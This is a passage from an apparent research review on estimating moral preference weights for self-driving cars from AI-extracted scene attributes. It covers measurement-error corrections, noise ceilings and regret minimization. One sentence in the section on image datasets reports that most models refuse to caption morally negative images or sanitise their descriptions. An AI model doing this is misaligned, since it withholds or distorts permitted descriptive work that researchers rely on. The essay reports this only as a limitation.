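An extractor should give the same attribute values when only the wording changes. Models' direct moral verdicts often change in such cases. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) switched stories between English and Chinese while holding the model's reasoning language fixed. Across nine models and two collections of stories, between 12% and 28% of verdicts flipped. A verdict can change even when the extracted values don't, for example because the model weighs harm differently, so a direct test of extraction would have to compare the attribute values.

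The extracted values also have to change when a small edit changes the scenario's meaning. Participants in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* thought it unethical to set traps for stray cats but ethical to set them for rats. A test set for an extractor therefore needs pairs that differ in wording but not in meaning, as well as pairs with similar wording and different meanings.

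Researchers can train and test image models on large collections of human ratings. *MoralCLIP* (2025) uses 2,941 images with 820,525 ratings from 2,716 people, covering five moral themes such as care and fairness. A classifier trained on these images gives a separate output for each theme. These themes are much broader than the attributes a vehicle needs, and a high score for "care" wouldn't show who is about to be hurt or how badly.

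Alternatively, one model can describe the image and another can score the description. But *MoralCLIP* reports that most models tend to refuse to caption morally negative images, or to sanitise the description. If the caption leaves out an injury, the second model can't score it.

A model's score should also come from the right evidence. *MM-SCALE* (2026) pairs images with written scenarios and records people's average moral ratings and whether they relied on the text, the image or both. Researchers can use these records to catch a model that gives the right rating but ignores the picture. But both datasets use still images, and a single frame can't directly show how fast a car is approaching a cyclist, which largely determines how bad the injury will be.

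## How errors in extracted attributes distort the weights

An extractor that overlooks an injury can lead a vehicle to the wrong decision even if every weight is right. Researchers may also need an extractor to estimate the weights, if respondents judge real street scenes or written stories instead of tables. Errors in the extracted values then bias the estimated weights. Recruiting more respondents makes the estimates more precise but doesn't remove this bias.

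### Attenuation

Suppose people rate how bad an action is, and their ratings depend on the harm it causes:

rating = weight × harm + other influences

The researcher doesn't know the true harm, only a recorded score that equals the true harm plus an error. The error is random, meaning that it averages zero and has nothing to do with the true harm or with anything else that affects the rating. A regression estimates the weight as

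cov(rating, recorded harm) / var(recorded harm)

where cov is the covariance, which measures how far two quantities move together, and var is the variance. The error is unrelated to the rating, so the numerator is the same as it would be without errors, weight × var(harm). But the errors spread the recorded scores out, which makes the denominator larger:

estimated weight = true weight × var(harm) / [var(harm) + var(error)]

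If harm has a variance of 1 and the error has a variance of 0.25, harm makes up a fraction 0.8 of the variance in the recorded score, and a true weight of 2 comes out as 1.6. Statisticians call this shrinkage attenuation, and the fraction is the reliability of the score. The weight shrinks because some scenes have a high recorded harm only through the extractor's error, and people rated those scenes as milder.

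Attenuation can be much worse in choices, which depend only on the difference between two options. Two ways of avoiding the same cyclist often cause similar harm. If their true harms have a correlation of 0.8, the variance of the difference is only 0.4, while the variance of the error in the difference is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The fraction is then 0.4/0.9, so the weight loses more than half its size. (If the extractor makes the same error for both actions, the error cancels.)

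### How an irrelevant attribute gains weight

We can extend the example by adding legality, which the extractor always scores correctly. Harm and legality violations each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.5, since harmful actions are often illegal. People's ratings depend only on harm, so the true weights are 2 for harm and 0 for legality. The error variance for harm is still 0.25.

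A regression looks for the weights, a for harm and b for legality, that reproduce how each recorded attribute moves with the ratings:

1.25a + 0.5b = 2

0.5a + b = 1

The numbers on the left are the variances and covariance of the recorded attributes. Those on the right are the covariances of harm and legality with the ratings, 2 × 1 and 2 × 0.5. The solution is a = 1.5 and b = 0.25. The estimated weight on harm is a quarter lower than the true weight of 2, and legality gets a positive weight although the raters gave it none.

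This spillover happens because legality helps to correct the extractor's mistakes. If two actions have the same recorded harm and one is illegal, the illegal one probably caused more real harm, and people rated it as worse. The regression therefore uses legality as evidence about harm, but a regulator reading the weights would conclude that people disapprove of rule-breaking itself.

For any correlation r and error variance v, the estimates are

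harm: 2 × (1 − r²) / (1 − r² + v)

legality: 2 × r × v / (1 − r² + v)

With a correlation of 0.8, the estimates are 1.18 and 0.66, so legality appears to matter more than half as much as harm. With a correlation of zero there is no spillover, which is an advantage of orthogonal designs. But researchers mostly need extractors for scenes that nobody designed, where attributes tend to be correlated.

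### What changes in a logit model

In a logit model, errors in one attribute shrink all the weights. If the two attributes are differences between two actions, with the same true weights of 2 and 0, the true harm still has a variance of 0.1875 after accounting for the recorded harm and legality. Multiplied by the square of harm's weight, this adds 0.75 to the variance of the unexplained part of utility. The logit model fixes that variance at about 3.29 for a difference between two options, so it scales every weight down by a factor of roughly √(3.29/4.04) = 0.90, giving estimates of about 1.35 and 0.22.

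The extra shrinkage does little damage to a goal function because it leaves the ratio between the weights at about six to one. The spillover does more damage because it gives weight to legality, which has none in the true ratio.

Tribbia (2026), in *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement*, used simulated data and a logit-type model to test a simple correction, which divides the estimated weight by the reliability of the measurements. The attribute was the quality of AI answers each user experienced, estimated from how users divided their time between tasks. The true weight was 1.0. The estimate was 0.785 with three weeks of usage data and 0.867 with seven weeks, which measure users' habits more reliably. In the main analysis, dividing an estimate of 0.876 by a reliability of 0.861 gave 1.017. Tribbia points out that this correction is exact only in linear models. It also can't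 remove spillover, because it treats each attribute separately.

### Misclassified levels

Attributes with distinct levels can't have purely random errors. For example, if the lowest level is "no injury", the extractor can only err upwards from it. How much the errors distort the weights therefore depends on how common each level is.

Suppose an extractor detects 90% of severe injuries and wrongly reports one in 5% of the other scenes. If 20% of all scenes contain a severe injury, 82% of the reported injuries are real, and a linear regression recovers about 79% of the true weight. If only 1% of scenes contain one, the same extractor is still right about 95% of the time overall, but only 15% of the reported injuries are real, and the regression recovers only about 15% of the true weight. An extractor with high overall accuracy can therefore still cause a regression to miss most of the weight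 on a rare harm.

Extraction errors can also inflate weights. Suppose no injury, minor injury and severe injury are equally common and have true weights of 0, −1 and −4. If the extractor records one severe injury in five as minor, a sixth of the recorded minor injuries are really severe. The estimated weight on minor injury becomes −1.5, while the weight on severe injury stays at −4.

*Correction of estimator bias in linear regression with categorical covariates* (Dias, Motta and Aono, 2025) shows how to reverse such distortions. Its method uses the probability of recording each true level as each other level, and how common each true level is. In the example, the researcher knows that the estimated weight of −1.5 is an average of five parts minor injury and one part severe injury, whose weight is −4, and can solve for the true weight of minor injury, −1. The paper develops the method for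 linear models, with genetic data in mind, and assumes that the attributes are independent of each other. That assumption rules out spillover, so the method suits a balanced design better than a collection of traffic scenes.

### Errors that follow a pattern

An extractor's errors may also depend on the other attributes. Suppose there is no random error, but the extractor rates harm 0.3 higher for each unit of illegality, perhaps because a description of someone running a red light sounds dangerous. True harm then equals recorded harm minus 0.3 × illegality, so a rating of 2 × true harm equals

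2 × recorded harm − 0.6 × illegality

The weight on harm is correct, but breaking the law now seems to make an action less bad.

Errors that depend on the kind of scene can create false interactions. An extractor with an error variance of 0.1 by day and 1 at night would shrink the estimated harm weight to 91% of its true value by day and 50% at night. A researcher might wrongly conclude that people care less about injuries at night.

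Errors that depend on people's choices are the hardest to correct. They can arise when researchers train the extractor to predict those choices, as in the leaky concept bottleneck that scored a child's injury higher than an adult's. The recorded injury then contains information about the choice that the true injury doesn't, while the usual corrections assume it contains no such extra information.

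Such patterns matter because researchers can't predict them from a model's general ability. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, had five language models label financial headlines as good, bad or neutral news for a company, using nine different prompts each, and then used the labels to explain the company's later stock returns. For returns over ten days, the median estimated weight on a "good news" label was 0.64, but the middle 90% of estimates ran from −1.58 to 1.19. The regressions also included the models' ratings of how big the news was, which may explain part of this spread. Still, a researcher who had tried only one prompt could have reported either a positive or a negative weight.

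### Corrections that use trusted values

Ludwig and colleagues recommend having people carefully determine the true values for a random subset of the texts, called a validation sample. The researcher measures the extractor's errors on this subset and uses them to correct the estimate based on all the texts.

They tested this on descriptions of 10,000 bills from the US Congress, which trained coders had sorted by topic. They estimated how a bill's topic was related to facts such as its sponsor's party. In each of 1,000 simulations per setting, they drew 5,000 bills and used the coders' labels for only 250 of them. Without a correction, 95% confidence intervals typically contained the right answer in 78% to 92% of simulations, depending on the language model. For two of the four models, this rate fell below 40% in the worst settings. With the correction, the rate was typically 93%. The corrected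 estimates were also more precise than estimates from the 250 labelled bills alone, so the model's labels were useful despite their errors. Results were similar with 125 labelled bills.

In these simulations, the extracted label was the regression's outcome, so the researcher can correct for errors by estimating how they vary with the sponsor's party and subtracting that variation. When the extracted value is an attribute, the researcher has to correct for both attenuation and spillover, usually with regression calibration.

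In the validation sample, the researcher regresses each true attribute on all the recorded attributes. In the example with harm and legality, this gives

expected true harm = 0.75 × recorded harm + 0.125 × legality

The uncorrected weight on harm is therefore 0.75 times the true one, so the true weight is 1.5/0.75 = 2. Legality picked up 0.125 × 2 = 0.25 from harm, and subtracting that leaves 0. With more attributes, the calibration coefficients form a matrix B, and

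corrected weights = inverse of B' × uncorrected weights

where B' is B with its rows and columns swapped.

Sondhi (2026), in *Bias-corrected Cox regression with AI-extracted covariates via calibration summary statistics*, works this out for medical data, where one company extracts attributes from patient records and other researchers analyse them. The Cox model predicts how soon an event such as death occurs. Each event contributes to the likelihood exp(V of that patient) divided by the sum of exp(V) over all patients still at risk, which is the logit formula with patients in place of options. The same correction should therefore work reasonably well for choices, although Sondhi doesn't test it on choice data.

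The method assumes that the errors don't depend on the outcome once the true attributes are known, and that the expected true values are a linear function of the recorded ones. The second assumption is only approximate for yes-or-no attributes. Even when both hold, some bias remains, and it can be larger when the weights are large or the extraction is poor. In the logit example, the correction raises the harm weight from 1.35 to about 1.8, which is still 10% too small, and lowers the legality weight from 0.22 to about 0.

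Sondhi also shows that two extractors with the same F1 score can have different calibration matrices, because the score doesn't measure which other attributes the errors correlate with. Anyone who validates an extractor should therefore publish the matrix and its uncertainty along with the usual accuracy figures, so that other researchers can correct their weights without access to the validation sample.

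However, a published matrix is valid only for similar scenes. In the severe-injury example, the same extractor kept 79% of the weight when severe injuries were common and 15% when they were rare. Its rates of missed injuries and false alarms stayed the same, so those rates may be safer to apply to new scenes if the researcher knows how common severe injuries are there.

### A correction without trusted values

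Trusted values may be hard to get for attributes such as moral responsibility. Canen and Enamorado (2026), in *When Predictions Become Regressors*, propose a method that needs none. The researcher randomly splits the texts into two halves and matches each text in the first half with the most similar one in the second. The extractor scores both. The match's score then serves as an instrument, a variable that moves with the true attribute but is unrelated to the error in the recorded one:

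estimated weight = cov(match's score, rating) / cov(match's score, recorded score)

If the errors in the two scores are independent, they drop out of both covariances. With a perfect match, the earlier one-attribute example gives 2/1 = 2 instead of 1.6. If the true harms of matched scenes have a correlation of only 0.7, the estimate is 1.4/0.7, which is still 2, but it is less precise.

They simulated texts with a true weight of −2. The table shows the typical size of the error in the estimated weight (root mean squared error).

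| Simulation | Uncorrected | Split-sample correction |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 texts, little noise | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| 20,000 texts, little noise | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| 20,000 texts, medium noise | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| 20,000 texts, medium noise shared by all texts | 1.01 | 0.92 |

The correction works well when there is plenty of data and the errors are independent. It does more harm than good when the sample is smallest and there is little noise, and it barely helps when the extractor makes the same mistake in every text.

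Canen and Enamorado also reanalysed two published studies. In German state parliaments, speeches on topics more typical of women received less applause, and the correction raised the estimated size of this effect from 0.100 to 0.138. The estimated effect on whether a speech got any reaction hardly changed. In a study of Chinese companies, the estimated effect of political risk on spending to reduce poverty rose from 0.016 to 0.021, but the standard error more than doubled, to 0.007, so the increase could easily be chance. The true effects are unknown in both studies, so the larger estimates are consistent with attenuation but don't prove that the corrected values are accurate.

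The assumption that errors are independent is doubtful for language models. If an extractor underrates harm in a scene with a half-hidden cyclist, it will probably do the same in the most similar scene. Canen and Enamorado acknowledge that closer matches may have more similar errors, and that using the same model for both halves can violate the assumption. Ludwig and colleagues object to the related idea of using one prompt's labels as an instrument for another's, because the labels come from the same model or from models with overlapping training data. They conclude that researchers should collect a validation sample. Canen and Enamorado reply that this isn't always feasible, since few people would fully trust anyone's label for the slant of a news article.

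A few trusted values could help show whether a particular extractor's errors in matched scenes are correlated. The split-sample method is so far limited to linear models, so a choice experiment would first need a logit version.

### Why imperfect embeddings push a mixed logit towards plain logit

Embeddings have no true values that a coder could supply, but they can still be imperfect proxies for what people care about. Christensen and Compiani show that poor proxies can make a mixed logit behave like a plain logit. In the book-choice experiment, the embeddings could affect predictions only through weights that varied between readers. If the embeddings describe the books badly, letting those weights vary doesn't improve the fit, so their estimated spread shrinks towards zero. The model then predicts that readers will switch to whichever book is most popular, however different it is.

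In a simulation of 10,000 people choosing among ten products, noise was gradually added to the attributes. As the noise increased, the uncorrected forecasts of where people would switch moved from the true share to the share predicted by a plain logit. The corrected forecasts stayed centred on the true share. Their 95% confidence intervals contained it 96% of the time with perfect attributes, and 82% of the time when the noisy attributes had a correlation of 0.7 with the true ones.

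The correction uses the model's own mistakes:

corrected forecast = uncorrected forecast + average of [c × (actual choice − predicted probability)]

Prices in the experiment varied at random. If more readers than predicted chose one fantasy novel when another was expensive, that would suggest the two are closer substitutes than the embeddings imply, and the correction would raise the forecast of switching between them. The factors c, which differ by person and book, determine how much each mistake counts. Christensen and Compiani derive them so that small errors in the fitted model cancel out. This cancellation relies on a linear approximation, so the uncorrected model must already be fairly accurate, and they provide a test for that. A second test checks whether the embeddings have enough dimensions. It rejected the two review embeddings based on word counts and accepted the two from neural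 networks.

For both accepted embeddings, the correction raised the share of books whose closest substitute the model identified from 40% to 70%, a gain of three books out of ten. Guessing would achieve 11%. With the preferred embedding, the uncorrected model had named *Please Tell Me*, the most popular book, as the closest substitute for all three. One of the three was *The Ashes & The Star Cursed King*. Compiani and colleagues had attributed that failure to the first choices, but the corrected model identifies the book's closest substitute using the same first choices, so they evidently contained enough information.

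Christensen and Compiani call the problem misspecification, not measurement error. In standard measurement-error theory, each observation has its own error. Here, thousands of readers chose among the same ten books, so every choice involved the same embeddings with the same errors. The model describes the ten books wrongly, but because the books are few and fixed, the readers' choices contain enough evidence to correct the description.

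If an experiment instead shows a new scenario in every task, each choice comes with new attribute values and new errors, so the number of unknown true values grows as fast as the data. Measurement error is then the right description, and the researcher needs trusted values or independent repeated measurements. Many experiments would fall in between. If 100 people each judged the same 30 scenes, there would be 3,000 choices but only 30 scenes' worth of extractor errors. More scenes would average those errors out, but another 100 people would not.

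The correction is also too narrow for a goal function, because it improves forecasts of switching among a fixed set of options without improving the weights on the embeddings.

### Weights for predicting and weights for stating values

Correcting the weights can make predictions worse. In the linear example with harm and legality, the uncorrected weights of 1.5 and 0.25 are the best possible weights for predicting ratings from the recorded scores, because they already account for the extractor's errors. The corrected weights of 2 and 0 reflect what people care about, but applying them to the recorded scores treats those scores as if they had no errors. The table shows the variance of the prediction errors, leaving out influences on the ratings other than harm.

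| Weights on harm and legality | Same extractor | New extractor without errors |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected: 1.5 and 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Corrected: 2 and 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

A researcher who only wants to forecast judgments, and who will keep using the same extractor on the same mix of scenes, should therefore leave the weights uncorrected. But this advantage disappears if someone replaces the extractor. With a perfect extractor, the old weights would still count illegality as evidence of harm, even though the harm score is already accurate. Suppose crossing a solid line would lower harm by 0.1 and raise illegality by 1. Under the old weights, crossing scores worse than staying in the lane by 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.10, so the vehicle stays and causes the greater harm. Under the corrected weights, crossing scores better by 0.20. Even with the same extractor, moving to a city where harm and illegality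 occur together less often could cause the same kind of problem.

The vehicle can use the corrected weight of 2 without changing its predictions. It first converts the recorded scores into expected true harm, using 0.75 × recorded harm + 0.125 × legality, and then applies the weight. The result is 1.5 × recorded harm + 0.25 × legality, as before. The separate conversion shows that legality counts only as evidence about harm. When engineers replace the extractor, they can update the conversion without changing the public's weights. In a logit model, this method is only approximate.

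### A validation procedure

A study that estimates weights from extracted attributes could proceed as follows.

1. Define each attribute and decide whose judgment would count as its true value. Ludwig and colleagues warn against treating a language model's output as the definition, because the attribute would then change with every new model. For estimating the weights, a separate group of respondents can supply the perceived values.

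2. Fix the extractor and its prompt, run it on every scene, and draw a validation sample from the same scenes. A few hundred may be enough for common attributes. But if one scene in a hundred contains a severe injury, 250 random scenes will include only two or three. The researchers should therefore add extra scenes in which the extractor reports a severe injury, and adjust for this in the analysis.

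3. Have at least two people score each validation scene without seeing the extractor's values or the respondents' choices. Random slips on a numerical scale make the calibration less precise but don't bias it. A bias that the coders share with the extractor will go undetected.

4. Calculate the difference in each attribute between the two actions, and regress the true differences on all the recorded ones. Check whether the errors vary with the type of scene. Check also whether people's choices help to predict the recorded values once the true values are known. If they do, regression calibration isn't valid for that extractor.

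5. Estimate the weights with and without the correction, and from the validation sample alone. To measure the uncertainty, redraw whole scenes at random many times and repeat both the calibration and the estimation each time. Because the correction is approximate in a logit model, simulate choices with known weights and errors like the extractor's, and see whether it recovers the ratios between the weights.

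6. Repeat the analysis with a different extractor. The uncorrected weights may well differ, but the corrected ones should agree to within their uncertainty. If they don't, at least one calibration has missed a pattern in the errors.

7. Publish the corrected weights separately from the calibration. Whenever the extractor or the mix of scenes changes, collect a new validation sample and update the calibration before using the weights again.

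## Flexible models as a test of interpretable ones

Even with perfect attribute values, a weighted sum can leave out something that matters to people, such as an interaction between age and blame. Its accuracy alone doesn't show whether this has happened. The six-attribute vehicle model predicted 63.8% of choices, and it could have missed the rest because its formula was wrong or because people answer unpredictably.

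A flexible model such as a neural network can help separate these causes. Researchers keep the readable model and use the network to test it. Where the network predicts choices much better, the readable model is missing a pattern, which they can look for and add as a term with its own weight.

### The noise ceiling

A noise ceiling is the highest accuracy that any model could reach on a set of choices, given that people don't always repeat their own. Suppose a person facing the solid-line task chooses to cross with a fixed probability of 0.8. If a researcher asks twice, the answers match when the person crosses both times or stays both times:

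0.8² + 0.2² = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68

If people choose with a fixed probability and repeat a choice 68% of the time, they make their more common choice, here "cross", 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). A model can do no better than predict "cross" every time, so no model can exceed 80% accuracy.

The ceiling can also be lower than 80%. Suppose people always repeat their answer in 36% of tasks and choose between two options with equal probability in the other 64%. They still repeat their answer 0.36 + 0.32 = 68% of the time, but the best possible accuracy is also 68%. A repeat rate of 68% therefore puts the ceiling between 68% and 80%, depending on how the inconsistency is spread across tasks.

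A single list of weights for everyone has a lower maximum accuracy than a separate model for each person. If 70% of people always cross and 30% always stay, personal models could be right every time, but a shared model can't be right more than 70% of the time.

### How consistent people's moral choices are

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, 52 people each gave at least 300 answers in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients came up twice in every session, with the order of the patients and their features changed. People gave their own most common answer at least 99% of the time on the three pairs where nearly everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% of the time on the three controversial pairs.

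These figures are ceilings on the accuracy of personal models, because a model that always predicts a person's usual choice would be right that often. Two answers from the same person to a controversial pair would match less often, about 80% of the time, judging by the published averages and spread.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. People took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice (13.7 seconds against 9.1 for one pair). They were also less consistent when their own estimated weights gave the two patients similar scores, as a logit model predicts.

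Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. Two models of the same person agreed on 83% of all possible pairs. Models of simulated people who applied one fixed rule without errors agreed on only 89%, so most of the disagreement comes from fitting a model to about 60 answers rather than from moral drift.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with eight features and analysed 404 people who had completed at least three sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. Neural networks, each trained on one person's answers, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the group with the least stable answers than for the group with the most stable ones.

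For that least stable group, errors also tended to grow with the number of questions since training. A fixed probability can't produce this, so some people's priorities must have been shifting. Others relied on fewer features over time, and Keswani and colleagues point out that this could be due to fatigue or to the person forming a considered view. A goal function should ignore fatigue and adopt the considered view, but we can't tell them apart from the choices alone.

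Interviews can reveal some of the reasons people answer inconsistently. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), a participant said that a patient's ability to work shouldn't matter, then used it in a later comparison as a sign of quality of life after the transplant. Some people also filled in missing information differently at different times. These inconsistencies look like noise in a dataset of choices, but stating the quality of life in the survey might remove them. A noise ceiling is therefore specific to a survey, and describing the options better can raise it.

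### Scientific regret minimization

Researchers can look for ways to improve a readable model by examining the choices it predicts worst, but in a large dataset many of the worst errors are due to chance. If 100 people answer a dilemma on which the public is evenly split, the observed share choosing either option has a standard error of 5 points. Across 10,000 such dilemmas, chance alone will typically put at least one observed share about 20 points away from the true value, and a researcher who starts with the largest errors will come to that dilemma early.

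Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, proposed comparing the readable model with a neural network's predictions instead. The name comes from the idea that modellers should regret only those errors they could have avoided. The method has five steps:

1. Fit a neural network to a very large set of choices.
2. Fit a readable model to the same choices.
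3. Find the dilemmas where the two models' predictions differ most.
4. Work out what those dilemmas have in common, and add a term for it to the readable model.
5. Refit the readable model and repeat until it predicts about as well as the network.

To see why this helps, let f be the true value that a model should predict, g the readable model's prediction, and y an observation equal to f plus random noise. Then

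average of (y − g)² = average of (f − g)² + variance of the noise

Replacing y with the network's prediction h gives

average of (h − g)² = average of (f − g)² + average of [2(f − g)(h − f) + (h − f)²]

The network is the better guide once the last average is smaller than the variance of the noise. That average depends on the network's errors, h − f, which shrink as the training data grow. Nobody can observe f, so Agrawal and colleagues took it as a sign that they had enough data when the network began to predict better than the readable model.

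### What the method found in the Moral Machine

They applied the method to 15.2 million decisions from the Moral Machine, the online game about whom a driverless car should spare, using only dilemmas between two groups of pedestrians. The interpretable model was a logit with a weight for each of the 20 characters, a penalty for swerving and a penalty for crossing illegally. The network had 42 inputs that fully described each dilemma, covering the characters on each side, the car's position and the crossing signal. The network did worse than the logit with small samples but better with large ones.

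The largest gap between the logit and the raw data came from a dilemma in which a car was heading for four people, with a dog and three cats in the other lane. Of 649 players, 99.4% chose to kill the people. The logit had predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11% and 26% of players made that choice, so Agrawal and colleagues concluded that the logit's prediction was not the problem. Chance is unlikely to explain such a result with 649 answers, so the answers were probably recorded incorrectly. The network was useful because it had also learned from the similar dilemmas.

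The dilemmas where the logit's and the network's predictions differed most were more informative. In these, the car could stay and kill a person crossing illegally, or swerve and kill an animal crossing legally. In one of them, the logit predicted that 70% of players would kill the person, the network predicted 27%, and the true figure was 30%. The logit had added the penalty for swerving to the penalty for crossing illegally, and the total outweighed the difference in value between the person and the animal. Players seemed to follow a rule that people come before animals whatever the circumstances, so the researchers added a term for it.

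The next group of gaps suggested a similar preference for the young over the old. The game's designers had deliberately varied both contrasts, so Agrawal and colleagues also added the other four the designers had varied: more or fewer lives, sex, fitness and social status. They could take this shortcut only because they knew how the game worked. In later rounds they added contrasts the designers hadn't planned, such as doctors or pregnant women against other people, and then combinations of contrasts with the crossing signal and the car's position.

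| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Characters only | 71.9% |
| Starting model: characters, swerving and illegal crossing | 75.6% |
| Six contrasts added | 76.0% |
| Further contrasts added | 76.4% |
| Two-way combinations added | 76.4% |
| Three-way combinations added | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Most common answer to each dilemma | 80.4% |

The interpretable model ended up as accurate as the network, with a visible weight on every term. The overall accuracy gain of 1.2 points looks small partly because accuracy changes only when a new term reverses the predicted answer. In some dilemmas, the starting model's predicted share had been off by 40 points or more.

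The last row estimates the noise ceiling for a model shared by all players, but the estimate is too high because it uses the same answers to find the most common choice and to score it. If only three people had answered a dilemma on which the public is evenly split, this method would give a ceiling of 75% on average, although the real ceiling is 50%. The network's 76.8% accuracy on new dilemmas is a lower bound, so the real ceiling probably lies between the two figures.

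Searching a dataset for patterns can turn up some that arose by chance, so Agrawal and colleagues tested three of their findings in new experiments. They registered their predictions beforehand and recruited 2,086 people.

- When the alternative was killing a dog, people spared criminals less often than other humans, by 11 to 28 points. All 18 comparisons were statistically significant.
- People partly excused children for crossing illegally, but less so if an adult was with them. Three of the four predicted differences were significant, and seven of the eight comparisons where the researchers expected no difference showed none.
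- When there was no crossing signal, people gave the benefit of the doubt to those they preferred to save, such as athletes, but not to large people. All eight predictions held.

Some respondents in the six-attribute vehicle study had described interactions like the one found for children, but that study's model couldn't test them. The finding about criminals shows why somebody should review each new term before a vehicle uses it. That term improves predictions, but a regulator may well refuse to let a car treat some people as less than human.

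### Centaur as a ready-made network

Few researchers have data on 15 million decisions, and finding the pattern behind a list of gaps takes patience. *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (Binz, Rmus and colleagues, 2025) tried to remove both obstacles. It replaced the purpose-built network with Centaur, a language model that Marcel Binz and colleagues had fine-tuned on more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. The experiments range from risk-taking to moral dilemmas, according to Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us*. A second language model was then used to rewrite the readable model's code based on the list of gaps.

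They tested this on an experiment in which people judged which of two products was better. Four experts had approved or rejected each product, and participants knew how reliable each expert was. The program started from one of three simple rules, such as following the most reliable expert who distinguished between the products. After five rounds, the new models had an average AIC of 80.7 (lower is better), compared with 72.5 for Centaur. The best new model reached 71.7. A typical new model was a weighted sum that gave extra weight to the most reliable expert.

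This was a small problem with four yes-or-no attributes, and the best model was selected from 30 runs. Unlike Agrawal and colleagues, the researchers didn't test the new formulas in a fresh experiment. The participants were new to Centaur, but others from the same experiment were in its training data, so the test provides little evidence about unfamiliar kinds of choice.

Critics have questioned whether Centaur responds to the experiments at all. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) found that Centaur could outperform specialised cognitive models without any description of the task, because it used patterns in people's earlier choices. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), Liu and Ding replaced the instructions in four experiments with an instruction to always answer "J". Centaur did not follow it and still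 predicted people's choices better than the specialised models did, though less well than with the real instructions.

If Centaur predicts a choice from someone's habit of alternating between left and right, its predictions will differ from the readable model's, and a researcher using regret minimization may look for a missing moral consideration when there is none.

The best reply is Oh and Gobet's (2026) *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. They trained smaller models on Centaur's data and removed information from the prompts of 27 experiments. Without the instructions, the models kept 84% of their advantage over guessing. When Oh and Gobet also replaced the content of what participants saw and were told with phrases like "a shape", the models did worse than guessing. They did worse still when given little more than the earlier choices. The models therefore depended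 heavily on the content of the experiments. However, the strange prompts may have caused part of the drop, and a model retrained on earlier choices alone might recover some of the loss.

Other critics object to Centaur as a theory of the mind. *Centaur: A model without a theory* (Bowers et al., 2025) argues that it behaves implausibly under simple changes to an experiment and that successful prediction isn't explanation. Critics in Science (2025) mention that it has superhuman reaction times and recalls far more digits than people can. Oh and Gobet agree that such models explain nothing about how people choose, but think the models can still be used to estimate a noise ceiling. That seems right, since the explanation is meant to come from the interpretable model.

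The more serious limit is that flexible models may predict poorly in unfamiliar experiments. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) reports that Centaur predicted people better than the model it was built from on tasks absent from its training data, but that doesn't mean it comes close to the ceiling. All 14 of Oh and Gobet's models beat the best untrained model on familiar experiments, but only three did on 18 new ones. Oh and Gobet conclude that a ceiling estimated this way is trustworthy only for the kinds of experiment in the training data. A survey about cyclists and solid lines would therefore need its own check.

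### Considerations that neither model can detect

The Moral Machine suited the method because the network and the logit received the same attributes. The network could learn only from characters, signals and the car's position, so a researcher could express whatever it learned as a term in the logit. If the network had used photographs instead, a gap between the models might have come from a detail that no attribute describes, and a researcher would have had to identify that detail before adding it to the logit.

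The method also needs a wide variety of dilemmas. The vehicle study has about 70 answers for each of its 30 tasks, so the observed shares are already fairly accurate and a network would add little. But many terms could explain a gap in 30 comparisons, and the data couldn't show which was right.

No amount of data will reveal a consideration that was absent from the scenes. Every outcome in the Moral Machine was a certain death, so the two models could agree perfectly and we would still learn nothing about injuries. Considerations that people imagine for themselves are also easy to miss. If everyone assumes that pedestrians who cross on red are drunk, both models will attribute the effect to illegal crossing, and no gap will appear. If only some people assume it, their answers will look like noise and lower the apparent ceiling. Researchers can find such assumptions by asking respondents for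 their reasons, then state the missing fact in a new survey and vary it.

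## Applying the weights in a moving vehicle

Even if a survey includes the right attributes and measures their weights well, the vehicle still has to work out the attribute values itself, several times a second, for every manoeuvre it might make.

### From sensors to a choice

In the solid-line example, the process would go roughly like this:

1. Cameras and other sensors record the street.
2. Perception software turns the recordings into a list of objects, such as a cyclist 15 metres ahead moving at 18 km/h and a solid line on the left.
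3. Prediction software estimates where each object could be over the next few seconds, and how likely each position is.
4. The planner draws up possible manoeuvres, such as staying in lane, braking or crossing the line. For each one, it calculates how likely a collision is and how hard the impact would be.
5. These results become attribute values, and the weights turn them into utilities. The vehicle starts the manoeuvre with the highest utility, then repeats the process with new sensor data.

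The goal function is applied last, so any scoring errors from earlier steps affect its ranking. It ranks only the manoeuvres the planner generates, so if hard braking isn't among them, no weight can make the vehicle brake hard.

Some attributes suit this process. A vehicle can measure its own speed, estimate other people's speeds and distances, and use these to calculate a collision probability. It can detect when a path crosses a solid line, although someone must decide beforehand whether that is a minor or a moderate violation.

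Other attributes are poorly suited to a moving vehicle. A camera can show a pedestrian running into the road but not why, so the vehicle can hardly determine blame. It can estimate age from height and gait, but not reliably enough to distinguish a 49-year-old from a 50-year-old, where the Dutch study of automated vehicles put a boundary between levels. Lasting trauma develops after the crash, so no sensor can detect it in advance. The vehicle could assume a typical level of trauma for each level of injury, but then the weight on psychological harm would just add to the weight on physical harm.

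### Weights under risk

The weights come from choices between certain outcomes, whereas a vehicle only ever has probabilities. The standard way to combine them is expected utility, which multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability. If staying in lane injures the cyclist with probability p, and crossing the line is safe, then

expected utility of staying = p × (−1.2)

expected utility of crossing = −0.6

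Crossing is better only if p is above 0.5, so a vehicle with a 40% chance of injuring the cyclist would stay in its lane. With the Dutch study's weights for a minor injury and a minor violation, the threshold is 54%. At a risk of 1%, the expected penalty for staying is 0.012, about a fiftieth of the penalty for crossing.

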